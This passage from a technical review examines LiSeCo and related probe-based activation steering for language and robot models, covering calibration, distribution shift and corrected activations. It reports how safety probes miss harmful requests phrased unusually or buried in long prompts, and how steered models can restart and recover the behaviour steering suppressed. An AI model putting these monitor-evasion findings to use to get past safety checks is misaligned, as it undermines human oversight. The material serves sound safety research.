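*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The probe is a linear regression that predicts a measurable quantity, such as how far the robot arm will move, and the user sets a permitted interval for that quantity.

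The probe averages the activations over all token positions, and the controller adds the same shift to every position. This provably moves the average with the smallest total squared change. With 300 positions, adding a shift u to each one gives a total of 300‖u‖². Getting the same effect from a single position would take a shift of 300u, which gives 90,000‖u‖². The guarantee covers only the average, so individual positions may still be outside the interval.

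Buurmeijer and colleagues tested the method with the model π₀.₅, in simulation and on a physical robot. The robot met the constraints more often and could still do its tasks, while computing time rose by only about 1%. Testing on robots also avoids the problem with scorers, because researchers can measure the arm's movement directly. But the result gives little support for using the method on language models, since height or speed may be far easier to represent linearly than toxicity.

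### An outside test of probe directions

Amo Alonso is an author of LiSeCo and of both follow-up studies, one on languages and one on robots. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside test of a similar method. Like LiSeCo, this method steers along the weights of a linear probe, but a coefficient sets its strength and it has no threshold. The paper compares it with prompting and other steering methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

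One task was to make a model follow a formatting rule, such as writing only in lower case, without stating the rule in the prompt. Probe steering raised average compliance from 0.5–3.2% to 28–39%, while stating the rule produced 90–96% compliance. When the rule was to end with a particular sentence, every steering method failed every time.

Steering along the probe direction also had side effects. It shortened Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning on mathematics problems by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. On a task where models judged whether an agent's action was safe, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

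These results count against the idea that a probe's weights are a dependable direction for steering. They don't settle how LiSeCo would perform, because a threshold could reduce the damage to reasoning by preventing needless pushes. The threshold would not help with the exact closing sentence, though, if the direction has no influence on that sentence.

### When a model returns to its task under steering

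A large model can sometimes recover from steering while the steering continues. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while pushing their activations towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. The researchers tuned the strength of each push so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

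When steered, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and started again. It once began an explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying positions, then restarted and gave a mostly sensible answer with a stray reference to a law of optics. Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses, and in under 1% for the four smaller models. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. Vectors computed from contrasting texts gave a similar rate, 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder.

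Two further experiments examined the restart and the text after it separately. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering, so the off-topic words are enough to trigger a restart. Under the same steering, text that followed a natural restart improved about twice as much as text that followed an equally long on-topic opening. Recent words therefore account for only about half of the recovery.

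McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same behaviour could interfere with steering for safety. There are two reasons to expect less of it with LiSeCo. First, their steering acted at one layer, whereas LiSeCo checks the activation at every layer from 8 onwards and corrects it again if the score rises. Second, their steering produced visibly irrelevant text, which seems to trigger most restarts. A successful toxicity correction produces a milder sentence on the same subject, with nothing obvious to retract. Language steering is more likely to cause restarts, because a sudden switch to Spanish after an English prompt looks like a mistake.

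The finding still matters for the guarantee, because a model can recover its original behaviour while the intervention stays in place. With LiSeCo, every probe score could stay within its limit while the unwanted content returned through directions that the probe ignores. Instructions in the prompt might make this more likely. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. Cheng and Amo Alonso's largest model had 8 billion parameters, a size at which McKenzie and colleagues hardly saw the effect, so their results are little evidence of how often it would occur with LiSeCo in a larger model.

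## What the probe's probability threshold means

For their main comparison, Cheng and Amo Alonso limited the probe score to 0.005. This limit corresponds to one unsafe text in 200 only if the probe is calibrated, and training a probe does not ensure that it is. The limit also determines how far LiSeCo moves an activation, so poor calibration changes the corrections.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

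Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, define the calibration error at a score p as

Δ(p) = p − (the share of cases with score p that have the property)

A perfectly calibrated probe has Δ(p) = 0 at every score. An overconfident probe gives scores that are too close to 0 or 1. At low scores, where safety limits lie, the fraction of texts that are unsafe is therefore higher than the score. For example, if 5% of the texts with a score of 0.01 are toxic, then Δ(0.01) = −0.04.

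A reliability diagram shows these errors. Researchers sort held-out texts into bins by score, then plot the share of each bin's texts that have the property against the bin's average score. A calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. Suppose one bin has 900 texts with an average score of 0.05, and 8% of them are toxic, while another has 100 texts with an average score of 0.9, and 70% of them are toxic. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.047.

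A low ECE is weak evidence that the probe is calibrated near a limit of 0.005, because with ten bins of equal width, every score from 0 to 0.1 falls into the same bin. Checking calibration directly at such a low limit takes a lot of data. If the probe is calibrated, about five of 1,000 texts that all score 0.005 should be unsafe, but chance could easily make it two or eight.

Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of texts on the correct side of the 0.5 boundary. It also differs from ranking quality, usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one. Multiplying all of a probe's logits by four changes neither accuracy nor AUROC, but it can make the probe's probabilities badly calibrated. A probe that gives every text in a balanced set a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish unsafe texts from safe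 ones.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and a language model's stated confidence distinguished the model's correct forecasts from its incorrect ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time.

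### The threshold as a distance

The boundary for a limit p is parallel to the 0.5 boundary, at a distance of

|ln(p/(1−p))| / ‖w‖

For p = 0.01 the numerator is 4.595. If w has length 5, as in the earlier worked example, the boundary is 0.92 beyond the 0.5 plane. A second probe with the same direction and the same 0.5 plane, but with weights four times as long, puts it only 0.23 beyond. Suppose the first probe is calibrated. The last column then gives the true probability at the second probe's boundary:

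| Limit p | Distance, ‖w‖ = 5 | Distance, ‖w‖ = 20 | True probability at the nearer boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 0.005 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.0001 | 1.84 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

With the overconfident probe, even a limit of one in 10,000 leaves a calibrated probability of about one in eleven. The larger weights also reduce the number of corrections. An activation at a distance of 0.5 on the safe side of the plane where the probe outputs 0.5 scores 0.076 on the calibrated probe and 0.00005 on the overconfident one. With a limit of 0.01, LiSeCo would correct this activation only if it used the calibrated probe.

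### Why the weights grow too long

RAPTOR penalises large weights because, when a hyperplane separates the training texts perfectly, scaling up w and b always lowers the loss. A text whose logit is on the correct side by a margin m adds ln(1 + e^(−m)) to the loss. Multiplying w and b by 4 raises a margin from 1 to 4 and cuts that text's loss from 0.313 to 0.018.

Perfect separation is likely when activations have thousands of dimensions. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) builds on a result by Cover about labels assigned by coin flip. In large datasets, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate such labels once the number of dimensions exceeds half the number of examples. With 4,096 dimensions, this holds for fewer than about 8,200 texts. If 90% of the labels are the same, the limit rises to about 16,000 texts. Labels that depend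 on the activations are even easier to separate.

These calculations assume normally distributed data, but real activations behave similarly. Gao and colleagues tested 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a hyperplane with no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases. They treat this as a diagnostic because some of their fits did not fully converge.

As the length of w grows without bound, its direction still converges. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) notes that with separable classes and fewer examples than dimensions, a logistic probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction as its penalty vanishes. This direction is perpendicular to the separating hyperplane that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The probe may therefore classify well while its probabilities become meaningless. *Theoretical characterization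 of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) shows that as the weights diverge, cases with a score of 0.75 have the property only half the time. By the same formula, so do cases with a score of 0.01. The boundary for every probability threshold approaches the 0.5 plane.

More data reduces the problem but does not remove it. Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident even when the data follow a logistic model and examples far outnumber dimensions. The error is roughly proportional to the ratio of dimensions to examples. For LiSeCo's toxicity probes on Llama, this ratio is 4,096/24,000, or 0.17, so doubling the number of comments would roughly halve the error.

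Their formula separates two causes. Let w* be the true weights, φ the angle between w and w*, and Z a standard normal random number. Among cases with score p, the share with the property is the average over Z of

sigmoid( (‖w*‖/‖w‖) cos φ · ln(p/(1−p)) + ‖w*‖ sin φ · Z )

Suppose the true weights have length 2 and the fitted weights have length 3. If the fitted direction is exactly right, 4.5% of the examples with a score of 0.01 have the property. If the direction is also off by 37 degrees, the share rises to about 12%. Rescaling the fitted weights can correct the probabilities in both cases, but it doesn't correct the direction in the second.

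### Penalties, early stopping and rescaling

RAPTOR adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, which makes a finite solution possible. Clarté and colleagues find that a small λ leaves the probe overconfident and a large λ makes it underconfident. An underconfident probe puts the boundary too far away, so LiSeCo moves activations further than the limit requires.

RAPTOR tries 100 values of λ for each layer, from strong to weak, and picks the most accurate. It then retrains the probe on the training and validation data together, scaling λ to the larger sample. Compared with a fixed penalty, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points across layers. It also made the direction more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the texts and retrained, the median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for the fixed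 penalty.

However, accuracy depends only on the 0.5 plane, so choosing λ by accuracy does not test whether w has the right length. The length matters most far from that plane, where RAPTOR's steering targets of 0.0001 and 0.9999 lie. Choosing λ by validation loss instead would be a small change. In Clarté and colleagues' calculations, it gave almost the same accuracy and usually less overconfidence, though the reverse held when data were plentiful and noisy.

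Early stopping also keeps the weights finite, but it makes their length depend on the training schedule. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained every probe for 1,000 passes over the data with Adam, a standard optimiser, and did not search for better settings. Their Spanish probes had about 1,600 training sentences with yes-or-no labels, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions in Llama and Mistral. A hyperplane can almost certainly separate the two classes, so further training would keep increasing the weights and the same limit would give shorter corrections.

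The user can also correct the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out texts. In the example above, T = 4 would turn the overconfident probe into the calibrated one. Platt scaling also allows a shift, replacing the logit z with Az + B. To use Platt scaling in LiSeCo, the user only has to convert the limit once, from c to (c − B)/A.

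*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) proves that, with enough held-out data, Platt scaling gives calibrated probabilities even when there are about as many dimensions as examples. No other function of the probe's logit comes closer to the true probabilities. The proof assumes normally distributed data and a true probability curve that the sigmoid closely approximates. The worse the fitted direction, the more Platt scaling has to shrink the logits.

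For the overconfident probe in the example, A is 0.25 and B is 0, so a true limit of 0.01 requires a raw logit of −18.4, or a raw score of 10⁻⁸. Michaelov and colleagues got their best language steering results with thresholds this extreme. Overconfident probes would explain that, although pushing activations deeper into the target region may help for other reasons.

### Measured calibration

Recent measurements of probe calibration differ widely. The worst come from *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which tested probes that predict whether medical statements are correct, across 16 combinations of model and writing style. The probes ranked statements well, but their average ECE was 0.341. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135, but 15 of the 16 combinations still exceeded 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration.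 For one model, the best cut-off for separating correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

The same experiment also tested isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the logits instead of a straight line. It reduced the ECE only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. The flat parts of the step function also make it unsuitable for LiSeCo.

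At the other extreme, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 or less for two kinds of linear probe on scientific papers, Reddit posts, reviews and news. Linear probes can therefore be well calibrated, and more complex probes may be less so. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 600 training examples per subject area, small neural networks had substantially higher calibration errors than linear probes.

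*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trains probes for calibration by minimising the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes less than cross-entropy does. But it doesn't solve the problem of separable data, because scaling up the weights lowers the Brier score too.

None of these probes measured toxicity, and Cheng and Amo Alonso evaluated theirs by accuracy. A user would have to draw a reliability diagram for each controlled layer, because each layer has its own w and therefore its own conversion from probability to distance.

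### Fitting the scorer's grades

Because LiSeCo fits its toxicity and sentiment probes to the scorer's ratings, a text rated 0.3 has a training target of 0.3, not a yes-or-no label. For a rating r and a probe score q, the loss is

−r ln q − (1−r) ln(1−q)

which is smallest at q = r. When texts with similar activations have different ratings, the best score is their average. Rounding the ratings first would lose this information: a group of texts all rated 0.3 would count as entirely safe, and the probe would learn a score near 0. With graded targets, a limit of 0.2 refers to a rating of 0.2, which is what the user wants to control.

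Graded ratings also keep the weights from growing without bound, because the loss rises when a logit overshoots the value that matches a rating between 0 and 1. The effect is weak when ratings are extreme. The ideal logit is −6.9 for a text rated 0.001 and −11.5 for one rated 0.00001, so fitting such ratings still requires large weights. The effect is therefore weaker for LiSeCo's toxicity ratings, which cluster near 0 and 1, than for its sentiment ratings, which spread over the whole range.

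The same score can therefore mean different things in the two tasks. A sentiment score of 0.3 may describe a mildly negative text, while a toxicity score of 0.3 more likely describes a group of texts in which the scorer rates about three in ten as clearly toxic and the rest as clearly harmless.

The probe learns the scorer's mistakes, including its errors in confidence. Bai and colleagues cite an image classifier with an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. If a toxicity scorer were similarly overconfident, a probe that reproduced its ratings perfectly would be too. More training texts would not fix the error, and a reliability diagram based on the scorer's ratings would not show it. To detect it, the user would need held-out texts with human labels, which could also be used for Platt scaling.

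Classification errors also accumulate. If the scorer agrees with people on 90% of texts, the probe agrees with the scorer on 90%, and their errors are independent, then the probe agrees with people on 82%.

### When unsafe text is rare

LiSeCo trains its toxicity and sentiment probes on balanced sets, in which half of the texts have the unwanted property. Most models produce such text far less often, so even a probe that is perfectly calibrated on balanced data gives scores that are too high for their outputs.

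Bayes' rule gives the correction. A score of 0.5 on balanced data means that the activation is equally typical of safe and unsafe texts, so it provides no evidence either way. If one text in 100 is unsafe, the probability for that activation is simply 1%. In general, the user adds ln(π/(1−π)) to the logit, where π is the true share of unsafe texts. For π = 0.01 this term is −4.595:

| Score on balanced data | Probability if 1% of texts are unsafe |
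|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 0.010% |
| 0.005 | 0.005% |

A limit of 0.005 then allows a risk of about one in 20,000, not one in 200. The calculation assumes that only the proportions of safe and unsafe texts have changed since training, so it doesn't account for a shift in the kind of text within either group.

A probability limit is stricter than it appears when unsafe texts are rare, and looser when the probe is overconfident. For the overconfident probe with ‖w‖ = 20, a score of 0.01 meant a 24% risk on balanced data. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, the same score means a risk of about 0.3%. The two errors happen to partly cancel here, so a user who corrected only one of them could end up further from the intended limit.

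### What 90% accuracy means for the corrections

Suppose that LiSeCo's toxicity probes, which are about 90% accurate, err equally often on safe and unsafe texts, and that 10 texts in 1,000 are unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags nine of the 10 unsafe texts, and the tenth gets no correction. It also flags 99 of the 990 safe texts, so 99 of the 108 corrections are unnecessary.

Stricter limits trade missed cases for false alarms. The size of the trade can be estimated by assuming that the logits of safe and unsafe texts follow two bell curves of equal width, with 90% accuracy and perfect calibration on balanced data. The last two columns are for the same probe with every logit multiplied by four:

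| Limit p | Calibrated: unsafe missed | Calibrated: safe corrected | Overconfident: unsafe missed | Overconfident: safe corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 34% | 6.7% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 70% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 0.005 | 0.04% | 78% | 3.6% | 22% |

At LiSeCo's limit of 0.005, the calibrated probe misses almost no unsafe texts but corrects more than three-quarters of the safe ones. The overconfident probe leaves most safe texts unchanged but misses about 90 times as many unsafe ones.

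Adjusting the limit for rarity can also let unsafe texts through. If 1% of texts are unsafe and the user wants a true risk of at most 1% for each activation, the right limit on the balanced probe is 0.5, which misses a tenth of the unsafe texts. A calibrated limit bounds the risk of each activation but doesn't determine the share of unsafe texts that the probe catches, so a user who cares about that share has to set the limit from measured outcomes.

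When Gao and colleagues skipped layers with weak probes, they required a validation accuracy of at least 70% for CounterFact, which restricted steering to layers 9 to 26, and at least 80% for steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, which restricted it to layers 3 to 26. Skipping layers avoids pushing activations along unreliable directions but leaves those layers uncontrolled.

They did not apply the rule to HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, where even the best layer of each model reached only 74–79% accuracy. They still pushed the probe score down to 0.0001 on this dataset, a level of certainty that would be hard to justify for a probe that misclassifies at least one text in five. The rule would not detect an overconfident probe anyway, because a layer can pass it with probe weights of any length.

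## Probe errors on unfamiliar text and on corrected activations

A reliability diagram shows how a probe behaves on held-out texts that resemble its training set. In use, LiSeCo applies the probe to other kinds of text, to other token positions and to activations that its corrections have altered. The corrected score stays within the limit in all these cases, but it may no longer track the property the user wants to control.

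### Spanish from poems, speeches and code

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested unfamiliar text on the language task. Their probes had learned to tell English from Spanish using sentences from online news, travel guides and textbooks. They kept those probes, allowed English scores from 0 to 0.005, and gave each model 100 English prompts from each of three other sources. The table shows the average probability that the continuation was Spanish, according to the language classifier:

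| Source of prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Llama and Mistral did almost as well on poems and speeches, and slightly worse on code. Gemma got worse on all three, and its drops on speeches and code are much larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.05. Some of the drop on code may come from the language classifier, because programming keywords are English even in a Spanish speaker's program.

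Cheng and Amo Alonso report that Gemma often wrote in French or Portuguese instead of Spanish. For example, when asked to continue a line of code, it added comments in Portuguese. The probe was trained only on English and Spanish, so its training data did not determine on which side of the boundary Portuguese would fall. Since Portuguese resembles Spanish, it may well fall on the Spanish side. Every controlled layer would then meet its limit even though the text was in the wrong language.

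In other failures, the models switched languages late or briefly switched back. Gemma continued a parliamentary sentence with more than 20 words of English before switching. Mistral switched to Spanish after a line of poetry but later returned to English for two words, in "The sunrise era increíblemente bonita".

One of Cheng and Amo Alonso's examples suggests that the text did not always keep its style and meaning, although they judged that it did. Llama only added Spanish comments and variable names to its code, but Mistral translated parts of the program itself, writing "si" for "if" and "cero" for 0. A language classifier would count this as a success even though the program would not run.

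The LiSeCo paper ran this test only for language, the task on which LiSeCo worked best, and not for toxicity or sentiment. For harmful content, the best evidence comes from probes that other researchers use as detectors.

### Harmful requests from another dataset

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on last-token activations from seven open models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests from two collections not used in training. On a new set of harmless instructions, they were right 79–95% of the time. Most of the new errors were therefore missed harmful requests, which LiSeCo would leave uncorrected.

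Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keeping the rest of the sentence. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of these requests. When a language model reworded the harmless requests, the classifiers correctly passed 83–100% of them. They had evidently relied on the typical phrasing of harmful requests. On familiar data, a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did almost as well as those based on activations.

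Better training data may not fully prevent this. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on 450 prompts from XSTest, a dataset that uses the same alarming words in safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and in unsafe ones. The probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.88–0.93 on held-out types of XSTest prompt, but 0.67–0.84 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

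The threshold transferred even worse than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19–34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because the probe gave them lower scores. This matters more for LiSeCo than the AUROC does, because LiSeCo compares the score with a fixed limit to determine whether and how far to move the activation.

Unfamiliar text also caused false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but at most 3% of everyday instructions. LiSeCo would therefore make unnecessary corrections mainly when people ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

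Updating the model can shift the scores too. Tsatsos applied the same probes to reasoning models that a developer had made by training the original models on a stronger model's answers. The AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.011, but the false positive rate on harmless, alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts rose to 38–68%. AUROC measures only how the probes rank prompts, so a user who checked it alone after an update would miss this increase.

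The most encouraging results come from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on varied synthetic conversations to recognise when a model's answer could have serious consequences. On six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, their better probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But with false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught just 43% of the high-stakes cases. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting noticeably improved the results.

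*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) helps explain why a few new examples can be so useful. It examines probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes deteriorate on unfamiliar tasks, but new probes trained on each task work well. The activations still contain the information, but its relation to correctness has changed. If toxicity behaves the same way, retraining LiSeCo's probes on text from the new setting might fix them, while collecting more of the original comments would not. Braun notes that fixed steering vectors also generalise poorly when the prompts change, so dropping the threshold would not avoid the problem.

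### Longer inputs

A probe can fail simply because a prompt is long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests in computer code, in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. The table compares two linear probes. One averages its scores over all tokens, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average that favours recent tokens.

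| Error | Average over all tokens | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| False alarms on very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| False alarms on harmless conversations about security | 8.2% | 75.4% |

A single harmful sentence hardly changes a probe's average score over a million tokens. Using the highest score instead catches the sentence, but any stretch of harmless text can then cause a false alarm.

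LiSeCo is closer to the second probe, because it corrects any new token whose score is above the limit. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit at some layer, a reply of 1,000 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one unnecessary correction. But a small unnecessary shift does less damage than a blocked request. Missed cases may be a bigger problem in long prompts, since LiSeCo's probe only receives the activation at the last position. A harmful request 500,000 tokens earlier affects the score only to the extent that attention has carried the information forward.

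### Finished texts and unfinished sentences

LiSeCo's probes can receive unfamiliar inputs even when the subject is familiar, because they are trained on the last token of finished texts but score every token of a reply. The last token of a comment is often a full stop, while the current token during generation may be "the" in the middle of a clause.

Suppose that being in mid-sentence lowers every logit by 2, regardless of the text's content. A limit of 0.005 corresponds to a logit of −5.29, so LiSeCo would accept a mid-sentence activation that would have a logit of −3.29, or a score of 0.036, at the end of a text. The real limit would be about seven times as high as the user intended. If being in mid-sentence raised the logits by 2 instead, the real limit would be about 0.0007. A test on finished texts would not detect either shift.

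The labels don't fit individual tokens either, because a toxic comment may contain one insult and 40 harmless words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) discusses this problem for probes that monitor a reply as the model writes it. Its simplest design predicts at every token whether the whole exchange is harmful. The method averages these predictions over consecutive tokens because one token with an unusually high activation could otherwise flag a harmless reply.

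LiSeCo does no such averaging and corrects every spike immediately. Averaging would reduce unnecessary corrections, but individual tokens could then exceed the limit, so the per-layer guarantee would no longer hold. The first words of an insult might also get through before the average rose.

The last token may be a poor choice even when the positions match. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared six ways of combining information across tokens, and the probe that used only the last token performed consistently poorly. The three best designs used every token. The researchers suggest that recognising a high-stakes conversation often depends on all of its context. The last token can draw on that context through attention, but a linear probe may not recover it from that token's activation.

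To reduce the mismatch, one could have the model generate texts, store the activations at every position and train the probe on all of them. The training data would include activations from unfinished sentences in the model's own style. Each position could have its own label, such as the scorer's rating of the next 20 words.

### What the score means after a correction

Suppose the text is familiar, the positions match and the probe is perfectly calibrated. Then one in 200 of the activations that the model produces by itself with a score of 0.005 comes from an unsafe text. The rate may be different for activations that LiSeCo moves to that score, because the correction can lower the score without making the text safer.

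The earlier model with two bell curves shows roughly how large the discrepancy is. If half the texts are unsafe and the limit is 0.005, LiSeCo moves nearly all the unsafe activations and 78% of the safe ones to the boundary. About 56% of the activations on the boundary therefore come from unsafe texts, although the probe gives each activation there a 0.5% probability of being unsafe.

After the correction, the probe's 56% can no longer be read as the probability that a continuation will be unsafe. The true rate could be very low if the correction removes everything that leads the later layers to produce unsafe text, or close to what it was before if the correction removes only what the probe measures. The probe score is the same in both cases.

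A corrected activation can be unusual. In the two-dimensional counterexample, the correction moved an activation from (1.5, 1.5) to (−1.10, 1.5). If x₁ and x₂ differ by about 0.2 in ordinary text, their difference of 2.6 after the correction is 13 times as large.

Very strict limits also give corrected activations unusual scores. In the model with two bell curves, only about 1% of safe texts score below 0.0001, the target that RAPTOR uses to remove a concept. A moderate limit can produce equally unusual scores if the probe separates the two groups almost perfectly, as it does for English and Spanish. The boundary then runs through the gap between the groups, which contains hardly any training examples from which to determine what a score of 0.5 means.

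### Testing corrected activations with a new probe

Cheng and Amo Alonso checked the corrected activations only with the same probes they had used to determine the corrections. It would be more informative to train a new probe on the corrected activations, using the labels of the original texts, and measure how accurately it still separates safe texts from unsafe ones.

In two dimensions, LiSeCo would fail this test completely. A safe text with activation (−0.5, −0.5) scores 0.27, so with a limit of 0.1 LiSeCo moves it to (−1.10, −0.5). The old probe gives this corrected activation the same score as the corrected unsafe one at (−1.10, 1.5), but a new linear probe that uses x₂ separates them.

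Researchers who work on concept erasure, the removal of a property such as gender from activations, use tests of this kind. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that after the erasure method LEACE edits the activations, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at the property. This is a much stronger guarantee than LiSeCo's, but a non-linear probe may still recover the property.

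*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the edited activations keep fewer dimensions. LiSeCo removes no dimensions. It only limits the position along one direction, and activations below the limit keep their different scores. A new probe would therefore probably recover most properties that a model represents in more than one way.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a method that passes a demanding version of the test. After erasing gender from representations of biographies, the researchers trained three non-linear classifiers from scratch. These identified gender correctly in 54.3–56.8% of cases, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The same kinds of classifier could still identify the person's profession about 74% of the time, so the erasure had not simply destroyed the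 representations.

LiSeCo's correction could fail such a test and still work, because the later layers might not use the remaining information to write toxic text. They may also need that information for something else. For example, a model that has just read an insult has to represent it as an insult to respond calmly, so erasing the information completely could make the reply worse.

A simpler check is to probe later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed activations along a probe's weights at one layer and measured the effect with probes at other layers. The effect appeared at the steered layer but vanished within a few layers, and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. This fits LiSeCo's results, where correcting many layers worked much better than correcting one.

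A LiSeCo user could run a similar check without training anything new by recording the length of the correction at each layer. If the corrections shrink quickly after the first controlled layer, the later probes no longer detect the property. If they stay large, either the later layers are restoring the property or their probes measure something different.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) steers activations at earlier layers, then checks them with a classifier at the last layer. LiSeCo normally corrects the last layer too, so this check would be informative only if the user left that layer uncorrected.

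### How far steering moves activations from natural ones

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures how far altered activations are from natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For three common ways of altering activations, including a shift along a mean difference, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. This happened even with methods that changed the model's behaviour as intended.

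LiSeCo chooses the shortest sufficient correction, but even a short correction can produce an unnatural activation if it changes one value in the activation without the others that normally change with it. *MANCE* (2026) addresses this problem in concept erasure by restricting edits to the region where natural activations lie, and reports that the edits then damage other information less.

Unnatural activations can affect the output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along a curve through the natural activations. Steering in a straight line led to output probabilities far from those the model produces without steering, while steering along the curve kept them close. The theory in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes, rather than shows, that the output becomes less reliable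 as steering moves activations away from the natural region.

The main danger for a safety filter is that damage to the output can be mistaken for success. In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) steered a model that generates protein sequences. They computed a toxicity direction as a mean difference, then tried adding and removing it. Both interventions lowered the predicted toxicity and made the proteins less plausible. If the direction controlled toxicity, adding it should have raised the prediction, so they suspect that steering simply disrupted the model.

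LiSeCo passes this check on familiar text. High target bands made the output more toxic and low ones made it less toxic, which disruption alone cannot explain. On poems, speeches and code, Cheng and Amo Alonso steered only towards Spanish, so they did not run this check on the unfamiliar text where Gemma failed.

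## Whether the probe's direction is the right way to move

Better training data can make a probe more reliable on unfamiliar text, but LiSeCo would still shift activations along the probe's weights w. This is the shortest shift that moves the probe's prediction into the safe region, but it may not be the one that disturbs the model least or changes the text most. RAPTOR's more general rule lets a user choose any direction that is not perpendicular to w and still keep the per-layer guarantee.

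### Weights for reading, patterns for moving

Suppose an activation has two numbers, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the text's toxicity and n is an unrelated property, such as formality. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s. But toxicity affects only x₁, and the probe subtracts x₂ only to remove n.

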